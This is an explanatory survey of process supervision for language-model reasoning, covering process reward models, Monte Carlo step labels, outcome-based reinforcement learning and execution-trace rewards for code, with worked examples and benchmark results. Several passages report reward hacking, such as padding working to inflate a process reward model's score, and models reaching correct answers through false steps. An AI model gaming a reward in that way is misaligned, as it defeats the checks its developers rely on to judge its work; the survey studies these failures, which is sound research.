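# Supervising Intermediate Reasoning Steps with Automatic Execution Checks

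## What it means to supervise a reasoning step

Process supervision trains a language model using feedback on its written working as well as its final answer. A language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time, and on hard questions current models write out a long chain of intermediate work before answering. A developer can reward the answer and ignore the working, or judge the working piece by piece. Judging each piece takes more work and requires a person or program that can tell whether one line of an unfinished argument is right. A computer can check some lines by running code or passing a formula to a solver. Historically, though, the judgements came from people, other language models, or statistics on finished answers, and the case for automatic checks rests largely on the shortcomings of those sources.

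Most of the vocabulary fits on one small problem. A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls; how many are left? Suppose a model writes:

1. The baker made 4 × 6 = 24 rolls.
2. After the sale, 24 − 9 = 13 rolls are left.
3. But 13 + 9 is 22, not 24, so the number left must be 15.

The final answer, 15, is right, but step 2 is wrong. A *reasoning step* is one unit of a model's written working. In this example each step is a sentence, but a step can also be a line of code, a function, a proof command or a call to an outside tool. *Outcome supervision* trains only on whether the final answer is right, so it accepts this whole solution. *Process supervision* trains on judgements of individual steps, so it can accept step 1 and reject step 2. A *process reward model* (PRM) is trained to score each step. It takes the problem and the working so far as input and returns a number between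 0 and 1. Training pushes this number towards 1 for steps labelled right and towards 0 for steps labelled wrong. An *outcome reward model* is trained only on final-answer labels.

Step 3 is correct on its own and rescues the solution, but it builds on a mistake. The two best-known human-labelled datasets give it no credit. In one, every step from the first major mistake onwards gets the label "incorrect", and in the other, labelling stops at the first wrong step. The boundaries between steps are also a matter of convention. Most researchers split the text at line breaks. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that this suits program code badly, where judging every line cuts through unfinished syntax and judging every function gives feedback too sparse to help much.

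### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. It used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers, and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of *correctly answered* problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step, so the baker solution would count towards it.

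The most outcome-based model was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely. It trained on its own solutions, keeping only those with the right answer. The process-based models started by imitating human-written worked solutions. At test time, every model generated 96 solutions per problem, and the final answer was either the most common one or one selected by a reward model.

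| Training | Selection among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human working | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human working | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human working | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
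| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

In the first two rows, the answers are about equally good, but the quality of the working differs. For a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days, one solution from the outcome-trained model states that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies by 2 and gets the correct answer, 12. Nothing in the model's training penalised that statement. The best trace error is 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

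The 3.4% came from an *outcome* reward model. Uesato and colleagues found that this model's step-by-step predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They guess that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can compute the answer internally. They warn against generalising, since bad steps seldom lead to correct answers in school arithmetic. The human step labels are also imprecise, even for problems this simple, because annotators often disagreed about which steps were wrong. The 19.8% is the average of 7.9%, the figure when a step counts as wrong only if both raters reject it, and 31.7%, the figure when one rejection is enough.

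OpenAI then tried the same comparison with far more labels and harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral in solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written to competition-style problems from the MATH benchmark. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Before most of the labelling began, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. To get more from each label, the team mostly showed people solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had a wrong final answer, since the PRM had to be mistaken about some step in each of them. As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer, so the dataset has few examples of solutions that reach a correct answer despite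 a bad step.

The PRM trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, choosing among as many as 1,860 candidates for each, and it beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting. Because the large-scale training sets were not comparable, Lightman and colleagues repeated the test with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Process supervision did better at every dataset size. They attribute this to credit assignment, since a rejected step shows where a solution went wrong and a rejected answer does not. They also think the result is compatible with the earlier near-tie on GSM8K, because in their own data a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the gap grows with scale.

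Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only for *selection*. They did not train the solution-writing model against it, so the study leaves open what happens when a model can learn what the PRM scores highly. Selection also requires combining the step scores into one score per solution. They multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is right. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *PSPO*, object that the product shrinks with length. Five steps scored 0.95 each multiply to 0.77 and twenty such steps to 0.36, so a model rewarded this way drifts towards shorter solutions. Their correction takes the *t*-th root of the product for a solution of *t* steps, which brings both back to 0.95.

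### Labels from models and from sampling

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and they get more expensive as the problems get harder. The obvious substitute is to ask another language model. *VersaPRM* (2025), which aims to build PRMs for many subjects besides mathematics, defines a GOOD step as correct, easy to verify, appropriate in context and insightful, and an OK step as correct but redundant or only partly useful. A step that would take extensive effort to verify is labelled BAD, even if it is true. This rule is sensible for a labeller with limited ability to check steps, but it also teaches the PRM to give low scores to steps that are hard to verify.

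How well such labels match other labellers' judgements depends on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies models that search for documents before they answer, and takes its labels from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. When the research team labelled 50 of the same solutions by hand, they agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps. Measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12, barely better than chance, for intermediate reasoning. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, and the labeller had to decide whether each one added "new useful information", a partly subjective judgement. The low agreement still matters because these are the steps that process supervision is meant to judge.

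Monte Carlo estimation avoids asking for an opinion. Math-Shepherd, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, made it the standard way to label steps without people. Cut the solution off after step *t*, let a model write *K* independent continuations from there, and count how many end in the known correct answer:

$$\mathrm{MC}(s_{1:t}) = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the right answer}}{K}$$

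*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) applies the procedure to plain arithmetic. A model has to compute 3*x*, then 2*y*, then their sum, for *x* = 51,290 and *y* = 90,718. It writes 153,770 for 3*x*, but the correct product is 153,870. The researchers cut the solution after each step and drew 10 continuations at each cut from Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Any continuation that keeps the wrong product ends in a wrong sum, so the score should drop sharply after the first step, as intended. It should also stay low after the second step, even though 2*y* = 181,436 is correct, because the continuations still inherit the earlier error. The score measures all the work up to a cut, so assessing a single step requires comparing the score after it with the score before it.

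In the baker example, suppose *K* = 8, with invented but plausible counts. After step 1, 7 of 8 continuations reach 15, a score of 0.875. After step 2, which contains the false 13, suppose 5 of 8 correct the error, as the original solution did. The score is 0.625, so a rule that labels a step "right" if it scores at least 0.5 would label this wrong step "right". A better model makes this worse, because if all 8 continuations correct the error, the score is 1 and no cut-off can reject the step. The opposite mistake happens on hard problems, where a sound step may get 0 of 8 because the model cannot finish from there.

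Comparing neighbouring scores helps somewhat. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to write tests that expose bugs, still uses Monte Carlo labels with *K* = 8. It applies the 0.5 cut-off only to the first step or after a score of zero; otherwise it divides the step's score by the previous one. With a threshold of 0.9, a step fails if the score falls at all, because the largest possible ratio below 1 is 7/8, or 0.875. The baker's step 2 has a ratio of 0.71 and correctly fails. However, the difference is only two continuations out of eight. If the true success rate were 75% both before and after a step, chance alone would produce a drop that large nearly one time in five. Raising *K* would reduce the noise, but it would require more continuations for every step of every solution and would not address repair.

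### Rewarding the answer and leaving the steps alone

While this work on step labels continued, outcome supervision returned in a simpler form. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is reinforcement learning in which a program, rather than a person or a learned model, determines the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For mathematics, a rule compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming problems, the code is run against a set of test cases. Answers in the required format earn a further reward. The first version, R1-Zero, was trained on these rewards alone and improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students.

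The algorithm behind it, Group Relative Policy Optimization, draws a group of outputs for each question, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and scores each one against the others. If output *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 outputs are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right output then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one output is right, its advantage is about +3.87, so training reinforces a right output more strongly when right outputs are rare.

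If all 16 rewards are equal, every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is then zero. Only the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model remains, so the model learns nothing about the problem from that group. This happens when the question is so easy that every attempt succeeds, or so hard that every attempt fails, even if some of the failures were sound until the last line. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which traces the wider move from step-by-step supervision to learning from outcomes, mentions a later algorithm, DAPO, whose dynamic sampling leaves such groups out. This saves computation but doesn't recover whatever was good in the failed attempts.

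Outcome-based reinforcement learning also assigns a single advantage to the whole output. If the baker solution had been among the 4 successes, its incorrect subtraction would have received the same +1.73 as its correct multiplication. The method cannot distinguish the two steps within one solution, so it has to rely on averages over many solutions.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that its developers did not use learned reward models, including process-based ones, for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models lead to *reward hacking*, in which the trained reward rises but what it is meant to measure does not improve. They also avoided these models because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline. The report lists process reward models (PRMs) among its failed early attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons given there: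 fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

These objections don't all apply equally to execution checks. Reward hacking and the burden of retraining are objections to learned scorers. A program that runs a step and compares the result isn't learned, though it has its own loopholes. Judging a step stops being difficult when a computer can settle whether it is correct, but someone still has to define what counts as a step, which is just as hard. DeepSeek still used learned rewards for general requests, where no program could grade the reply. It trained the final model against learned models of human preference, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the second reinforcement learning stage, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

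PRMs remained in use after January 2025. Zheng and colleagues catalogue dozens of them in mathematics, code, web agents, robotics, medicine and finance, and describe two uses. At test time, PRMs rank finished solutions or steer a search through unfinished ones. In reinforcement learning, they supply a reward at every step, which is the use DeepSeek rejected. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that step labels cost several times what answer labels do, because solutions in two common benchmarks average 7.1 and 13.4 steps. They also judge PRMs easier to hack than outcome reward models, for instance by padding the working. Their evidence for this is weak. They show that step length in PRM800K varies more than solution length (a standard deviation of 71.7 tokens against 50.6), but uneven steps are little indication of whether a model can exploit them. Their worry about "echo chambers" is more persuasive.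 A PRM that learned from the output of a similar model misses the same errors as that model, and will approve steps it was supposed to reject. Good marks on a fixed benchmark don't rule this out, because a model in training soon produces working unlike anything in the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues want rewards to rest on compilers and formal verifiers instead.

### Grounded labels

A step label is *grounded* if it comes from a procedure whose result does not depend on a model's opinion of the step. PRM scores and the labels in *PRO-Step* are not grounded. An automatic *check* is any automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a step or an answer. Whether its labels are grounded depends on what it examines, and there are three cases.

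Sometimes the step itself is checked. Step 2 of the baker solution claims that 24 − 9 = 13. A computer evaluates the left side, gets 15 and rejects the step, even if a later step repairs the error. The check only tests whether the claim is true, so it would have passed 24 + 9 = 33, which is true but doesn't help solve the baker problem.

Other checks test a *consequence* of the step. If the answer 15 matches the key, or a program containing the step passes its tests, the step gets some of the credit. Monte Carlo labels are checks of this kind. They count as grounded because no model judges step 2, but they depend heavily on what a model can do next, so a false subtraction can be labeled "right". The more work there is between the step and what the computer checks, the more a pass or fail reflects that other work.

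The check can also run on a *translation* of the step. Many steps are ordinary sentences that a computer can't run, so a model first rewrites them in a formal language. Suppose 24 rolls were made and 9 were sold, and a step reads "after the sale, 13 rolls are left". If the model translates this as "rolls left = rolls made − rolls sold", the formula is false for these numbers, and a solver will refute it. If the model translates it as "fewer rolls are left than were made", the formula is true, and the solver will accept it. The solver is right about the formula both times, but it doesn't check whether the formula means the same as the sentence. If only another language model checks that, the result still depends on a model's judgment.

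## Steps that state what a running program does

Some steps need no translation because they are already claims about a program, such as "after line 4 runs, `best` is 3". The Python interpreter can record each line as it runs and the value of every variable afterwards. Checking the step only requires comparing it with this record, called a *trace*.

Here is a program meant to find the highest of three temperatures:

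```
1  best = 0
2  for x in [3, 8, 5]:
3      if x > best:
4          best = x
5  print(best)
```

Line 2 takes the readings one at a time. The first reading, 3, is above 0, so line 4 stores it in `best`. The second, 8, replaces it. The third, 5, fails the test on line 3, so the program goes back to line 2, finds no readings left, and prints 8.

Suppose a model makes one mistake in predicting this run. It predicts that 3 also fails the test, so that line 4 doesn't run on the first pass.

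| Question | Trace | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `best` after line 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `x` after line 2 runs for the 1st time | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Next line after line 3 runs for the 1st time | line 4 | line 2 | 0 |
| `best` after line 4 runs for the 1st time | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Next line after line 4 runs for the 1st time | line 2 | line 2 | 1 |
| `x` after line 2 runs for the 2nd time | 8 | 8 | 1 |
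| Next line after line 3 runs for the 2nd time | line 4 | line 4 | 1 |
| `x` after line 2 runs for the 3rd time | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Next line after line 3 runs for the 3rd time | line 2 | line 2 | 1 |
| Next line after line 2 runs for the 4th time | line 5 | line 5 | 1 |
| Printed output | 8 | 8 | correct |

The output is right because the second pass overwrites `best` regardless of what happened on the first. Outcome supervision would give this attempt full marks. The trace shows the mistake, and the attempt loses two points because the model also incorrectly states that line 4 first runs when `x` is 8.

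### Questions made from traces

The questions in the table follow the rules that *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses to train a model on execution. Whenever a statement changes a variable, a script generates questions about the new value and its type (whole number, text, list and so on). Whenever the program reaches an `if`, `for` or `while` line, or jumps backwards, the script generates a question about which line runs next. The temperature program yields 15 questions, and training samples at most ten per program. The model receives the sampled questions and the question about the final output in one prompt. It reasons in free text, which is not checked, and then lists its answers, which must match the trace exactly.

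The reward combines the two kinds of answer:

$$R_{\text{white-box}} = 2\left((1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{white}}\right)$$

*R*<sub>output</sub> is 1 if the predicted output is right and 0 if not, *R*<sub>white</sub> is the share of trace questions answered correctly, and α is 0.5. The attempt in the table gets a reward of 2(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.8, and a flawless one gets 2. This difference matters most when every attempt at a program gets the output right. The model would then learn nothing from a reward for the output alone, but this reward is still higher for attempts with more accurate intermediate states.

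Each step is checked separately, but the reward is still one number per response, so the eight right answers and the two wrong ones get the same advantage.

To get suitable programs, Tang and colleagues had a language model write short functions, about ten lines on average, around each of Python's built-in types and methods. They ran every function and discarded those that crashed. They then kept only the cases where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model with seven billion parameters, predicted the output correctly in at most three of ten tries. This left 119,358 examples.

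The first of the two training stages teaches execution. In a warm-up, the 7B model imitates 30,000 worked predictions by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning on another 30,000 examples follows. Half of those use the white-box reward. In the other half, the model is given an output and has to propose an input that produces it. Several inputs may work, so there is no single trace to ask about, and the reward is 2 if the proposed input gives the right output and 0 otherwise. The second stage trains the model to write code, and the reward is the share of *unit tests* the code passes. A unit test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with a known answer.

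After the first stage the model scored as follows, in percent. The average covers seven scores, including three that the table leaves out.

| Model | Predict output (CRUXEval) | Predict input (CRUXEval) | Variable state (REval) | Next line (REval) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 61.0 | 66.0 | 51.7 | 49.7 | 60.8 |
| 7B, warm-up and output reward | 83.5 | 84.3 | 67.2 | 51.4 | 76.3 |
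| 7B, warm-up and white-box reward | 85.6 | 81.0 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 80.8 |
| Same, next-line questions only | 84.1 | 82.6 | 68.8 | 74.7 | 79.9 |
| Same, variable questions only | 84.9 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 54.6 | 78.1 |
| 32B, no such training | 78.2 | 83.4 | 66.7 | 68.7 | 77.9 |

The 7B model outscores a 32B model from the same family, but the 32B model had none of this training. A fairer comparison is with a 7B model that had the same warm-up and was rewarded only for predicting outputs and inputs. The white-box reward raises the average by 4.5 points over that model. More than nine-tenths of the gain comes from the variable-state and next-line tests, whose questions are almost the same as those used in training. Output prediction improves by about two points, and input prediction gets worse by three.

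Training on only one kind of question helps little with the other. Training on variables alone raises next-line accuracy from 51.4% to 54.6%, and training on next lines alone raises variable-state accuracy from 67.2% to 68.8%. A model that had learned to simulate the program's execution might show larger gains on the kind it wasn't trained on. The exact weight of the trace questions hardly matters, since the average stays between 80.6 and 80.8 with α at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

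### Printed checkpoints

*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) places its checks inside the program. GPT-4o inserts `print` statements after important assignments, after loops and before a function returns. The interpreter then runs the altered program, and the printed values become the correct answers, so GPT-4o chooses only where the checks go. The model being trained has to reason about each `print` in turn and predict the value it will show.

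Print statements are not placed inside loops, because they would make traces too long. In the temperature program, the rules allow one print after line 1 and one after the loop, which output 0 and 8. The mistaken model predicts both values correctly, so it is not penalized. ExecVerify can catch the mistake because its questions cover individual passes through a loop, provided that the sample includes one of the relevant questions.

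StepCodeReasoner assigns credit more precisely, however. Each printed value gets its own reward *r*ᵢ, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and its own group-relative advantage, calculated against the other attempts at the same `print`. To this the method adds 0.3 times a second term, which for the *i*-th of *n* values is

$$A_i^{\text{intra}} = r_i\left(1 + \frac{1}{n-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{n} r_j\right)$$

The sum counts as zero for the last value. The term is meant to favour right steps that lead to more right steps. If an attempt prints six values and only the first three are right, the term is 1.4, 1.25 and 1 for those three and 0 for the others.

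That pattern comes from an example in the paper's appendix. A function builds a text from five pieces, and the model predicts three of them correctly. It gets the other two wrong, one of them by misapplying Python's `capitalize` method, and assembles a wrong text from the pieces. Its final answer is still the correct text, which contradicts its previous line. Outcome supervision would give the response full marks, while the stepwise scoring gives it 1.48 out of 2.

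The example also shows a weakness in the second term. The function computes its five pieces independently, yet a correct third piece earns less because the model later mishandled the fourth. The formula measures whether correct steps come before other correct steps but does not test whether they helped.

A model can predict a program's output correctly while getting many of the intermediate values wrong. *StepCodeReasoner* reports that a model rewarded only for final answers got 84.5% of outputs right on CRUXEval but only 66.3% of the printed values. Assuming each problem has the same number of prints, more than a fifth of the values in the problems it got right must have been wrong, even if every value in the problems it failed was wrong too. A model with the same warm-up but stepwise rewards got 91.6% of outputs and 80.7% of values right. By the same arithmetic, at least about 12% of the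 values in its correctly answered problems were still wrong, so the paper overstates its result in claiming that the method effectively eliminates right answers from flawed reasoning.

The interpreter's advantage over a model judge is clearer. GPT-4o correctly judged whether individual predicted values were right 72.6% of the time. The interpreter makes no such errors, but it checks only the printed values. The free text between them goes unchecked, as in ExecVerify, and the paper suggests using a PRM to check it.

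The benefit also depends partly on giving the model the prints. The trained model averaged 91.1% on CRUXEval with the prints and 84.8% on the original programs without them. The lower score is slightly below the 86.0% of CodeReasoner-7B, an earlier model that learned from final answers.

### Traces rewritten as training text

A trace can also supply the steps themselves. Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, ran about 15,000 Python programs under a debugger that logs every line and variable change. They then had Qwen3-32B rewrite each log as ordinary step-by-step reasoning, keeping the exact values. For the temperature program, the text might begin, "The first reading is 3, which is above 0, so the highest so far is 3." The smaller models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B learned to reproduce these texts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of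 Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a similar method with a corpus of 2.6 million samples.

Imitation trains the small model on supplied text, whereas a reward scores the model's own attempt at the problem. Imitation raises the probability of each word in the text and gives the number 3 no more weight than the word "so". If the model would have written that the highest reading is still 0, it never writes that sentence during training, so the error can't be penalized. A trace-based reward checks the values in the model's attempt and ignores the wording. Tang and colleagues object for these reasons that imitation can teach a model to sound like the explanation without following the execution. Imitation is still useful when the model rarely gets anything right and there are few correct attempts to reward, and both ExecVerify and StepCodeReasoner start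 with it.

The rewriting also introduces some errors. Every text came from an accurate log, but in a sample of 200, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 judged the intermediate steps correct in 91.5%. When Qwen3-32B was given the program but no log and wrote its own reasoning, the figure was 73.0%. One of those unaided texts lists the rearrangements of the letters "hrf" and includes the impossible "rhn" in an intermediate step, but still ends with the correct list. Both percentages depend on a model's judgement, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the log helps.

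Leaving out the rewriting gives much worse results. On seven reasoning tests, the average scores of models trained to produce the raw logs fell from 56.7% to 36.4% (Qwen3-4B) and from 58.2% to 41.7% (Qwen3-8B). Jung and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference in format between debugger logs and natural-language reasoning.

### How far the skill carries

Predicting what a program does is useful mainly if it helps with another task, most obviously writing code, since anyone with the program can usually run it. After its second stage, the ExecVerify model averaged 57.1% on nine code-writing scores, against 53.9% for the same base model trained on unit tests alone. The advertised gain is "up to 5.9%"; the individual scores rise by between 0.1 and 10.1 points. Part of the average gain comes from the extra training in the first stage, whatever its content. A model with the same warm-up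 and rewards for outputs and inputs, followed by the same unit-test training, reached 54.9%. The trace questions therefore add about two points.

StepCodeReasoner reports a smaller gain. Its model averages 64.8% on three code-writing benchmarks, 1.4 points above Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model it started from. The paper presents the result as a 3.5% relative improvement over CodeReasoner-7B, which averages 62.6%, lower than Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's 63.4%.

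Jung and colleagues used tests of mathematics, logic and science as well as code. Their texts raised the seven-test average from 56.7% to 58.5% for the 4B model and from 58.2% to 61.5% for the 8B model. Texts written by the same teacher without the logs gave 56.9% and 57.8%, so grounding the texts in the logs seems to matter. More than half of the larger model's gain came from one coding test, where its score rose from 45.8% to 58.2%. It also gained 4.5 points on graduate-level science questions, but lost about a point on one of the two mathematics tests.

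*Do Code Semantics Help?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), however, found little benefit from adding traces in several formats when fine-tuning three models to repair faulty programs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, DeepSeek-Coder scored 35.7% after training without traces and between 29.0% and 36.1% with them. The best format improved program repair by at most 1.4 points. The study tests a weaker use of traces than ExecVerify does, because it adds them to the prompt and doesn't reward the model for predicting them. But it compares each model with one trained the same way without traces, a control that much of the more favourable evidence lacks.

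The most direct use of the skill is letting a model test its own code without running it. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) first trained models on traces rewritten as prose, then rewarded them for correct final outputs but not for intermediate states. Their model writes a solution to a contest problem, predicts what it will print on the sample tests, and decides whether to submit or revise. It solved 63.2% of 282 problems, compared with 60.8% for a model trained only to solve problems and answering once. It solved 65.3% when feedback from real runs replaced its own predictions.

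The extra attempts alone can't explain this. When Maimon and colleagues ran the same procedure on Qwen3-32B without the training, its score fell by 10.6 points because it predicted outputs badly and didn't use the feedback. So the skill carries over to writing programs, but real execution is still better where possible. The trained models also still have difficulty simulating heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers.

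### The program that was wanted

The temperature program has a bug. If the readings are −3, −8 and −5, none exceeds the starting value of 0, so line 4 never runs and the program prints 0 instead of −3. A model that correctly predicts every line of this run makes only true statements and earns the full 2 points, but the answer to the question "what was the highest temperature?" is wrong.

The same gap can occur in training data. Jung and colleagues used programs that came without problem statements, so a language model wrote the problems afterwards from the code. The log guarantees that the reasoning fits the program, but not that the program solves the problem as written.

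Tang and colleagues give an example from code writing. The task is to count the stretches of a text in which *at least one* character appears *k* times or more. A model trained without trace questions wrote a program that requires *every* character in the stretch to appear that often. An interpreter would record that program's run without raising an error, and a perfect prediction of the trace would repeat the misunderstanding. A check can catch the mistake only if it includes the correct output, for instance from a test case whose answer someone has worked out beforehand.

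## Steps judged by running the code they lead to

Only a finished program can be tested this way, and much of what a model writes before finishing one can't run. For example, "Keep the highest reading seen so far" is a plan in prose, and a program cut off after its third line may stop in the middle of a loop. Researchers score such a step by the result of running code built from it or around it.

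### Functions and lines inside a working program

A function is the easiest case because it can have its own tests. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) start from programming problems with known solutions. A 32-billion-parameter coding model splits each solution into several functions, and the researchers keep the new version only if it still passes the problem's original tests. The same model writes unit tests for each function. The researchers then remove the code inside the functions, leaving their names and descriptions, and have the model being trained fill them in eight times per problem.

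A newly written function is tested by inserting it into the known solution and leaving every other function unchanged. If it then fails its tests, the other functions can't be the cause. Each function gets a pass or fail label, or no label if it has no usable test. The complete program is labeled separately, using the problem's original tests.

Training uses KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), a method that learns from outputs marked individually as good or bad. For each function *i*, it measures how much more likely the model is to write that function than a frozen copy of the model from before training:

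$$r_i = \sum_{t \in \text{function } i} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> and π<sub>ref</sub> are the probabilities that the model and its frozen copy give to each fragment of text *y*<sub>t</sub>, given everything before it. The loss is 1 − σ(0.1(*r*ᵢ − *z*)) for a function that passes and 1 − σ(0.1(*z* − *r*ᵢ)) for one that fails, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and *z* estimates how far the model has drifted from the frozen copy overall. Training tries to reduce this loss, which makes passing functions more likely and failing ones less likely. Ordinary KTO applies the same formula to whole programs, so if one of a program's four functions is faulty, it makes all four less likely. Nechnech and colleagues add the two losses together, so that the function-level loss favours the three sound functions and penalises the faulty one.

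The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved on the two hardest benchmarks.

| Training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Program labels only (KTO) | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Function labels only | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Both | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Both, leaving out function labels that conflict with the program label | 11.5 | 11.9 |
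| Both, with function labels from GPT-5.4 mini | about 9.5 | about 11.2 |

The paper reports improvements over KTO of 11.3% and 9.5%, but these are relative figures for gains of 1.3 and 1.1 points. Each problem on BigCodeBench Hard is worth about 0.7 points, so the model solved roughly two more problems there. The gains still appeared in averages over three training runs, which were 12.8% against 11.3% for KTO on BigCodeBench Hard and 12.3% against 10.9% on LiveCodeBench. On the other five benchmarks, the averages differed by at most 0.2 points.

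Almost all of the gain depends on cases where the two kinds of label disagree. One program for scheduling tasks passes every original test, although one of its functions understates the time needed when there are many tasks. The function's own tests expose this defect, which a program label cannot show. The function's label can also be the wrong one. In a problem about pairing shoes, the only surviving test for the main function uses an empty list, so the function passes even though it is incorrect.

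To test whether the labels identify the real fault, Nechnech and colleagues replaced the failing functions with known-good versions in failing programs that had both passing and failing functions. This repaired 74.9% of the programs, and the rest must contain faults that the function tests missed or never covered. Replacing the same number of functions at random repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2%. GPT-5.4 mini was a poor substitute for running the tests. Given each function and its tests, it agreed with the real result for 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones, and training on its labels led to worse results on BigCodeBench Hard than using no function labels.

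The method needs solutions that can be split into testable functions. Only 43.9% of the eligible problems from TACO, one of the two sources, had solutions that still passed their tests after being split. The hardest problems in both sources were not eligible.

In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to pieces of code too small to have their own tests. They divide a correct solution into lines or blocks and have DeepSeek-R1 rewrite one piece at a time, either changing what it does (a mutation) or keeping its behavior but writing it differently (a refactoring). They then put the rewritten piece back into the otherwise correct program and run the problem's tests. They label the piece "chosen" if the program passes every test and "rejected" if it doesn't. Each training example leaves out the code after the piece,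 so a model learns to judge or write the piece from the problem and the code before it.

They used the labels for single lines to train a PRM, which supplied rewards for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They used the labels for blocks to train the coding model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes chosen versions more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. On APPS+, a set of programming problems, the PPO version solved 35.2%, less than the 36.1% of StepCoder, the best method with outcome supervision. Ye and colleagues suggest that the PRM or its line-by-line data generalised poorly. The DPO version beat StepCoder by 2.7 points. Since the two versions differ in both step size and training algorithm, the comparison doesn't show which mattered. StepCoder's score came from its original paper, not from a new run.

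Keeping the rest of the program fixed makes it easy to tell which line caused a failure, but it also makes the label depend on one solution. Suppose the original program finds the highest temperature by setting `best = 0` and then looping over the readings, and a rewrite replaces that first line with `readings.sort()`. The loop then crashes because `best` doesn't exist, and the new line gets the label "rejected", even though it would have been a fine first line for a program that sorts the readings and takes the last one.

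Weak tests cause the opposite mistake. In an earlier version of the work, Ye and colleagues used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. Some faulty lines passed all the tests, so the researchers had a language model write more tests to cover every path through the code.

### Plans and critiques

A plan has no place in a program where it could be swapped in and out. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CodePRM*, label each "thought", a step of prose planning, by the programs that follow from it. A model proposes several first thoughts, continues each one in several ways, and at various points writes a complete program. Each program runs on test cases hidden from the model. The label of a thought is the average pass rate of all the programs that descend from it:

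$$p(s) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{c \in R} p(c)$$

where *R* is the set of those programs and *p*(*c*) is the share of tests that program *c* passes. In the paper's example, one thought leads to three programs with pass rates of 0.52, 0.00 and 0.10, so its label is 0.21. Three programs on another branch score 0.96, 0.86 and 1.00. The thought from which both branches grew gets the average of all six, 0.57. This is close to Monte Carlo labelling, except that a program can earn partial credit.

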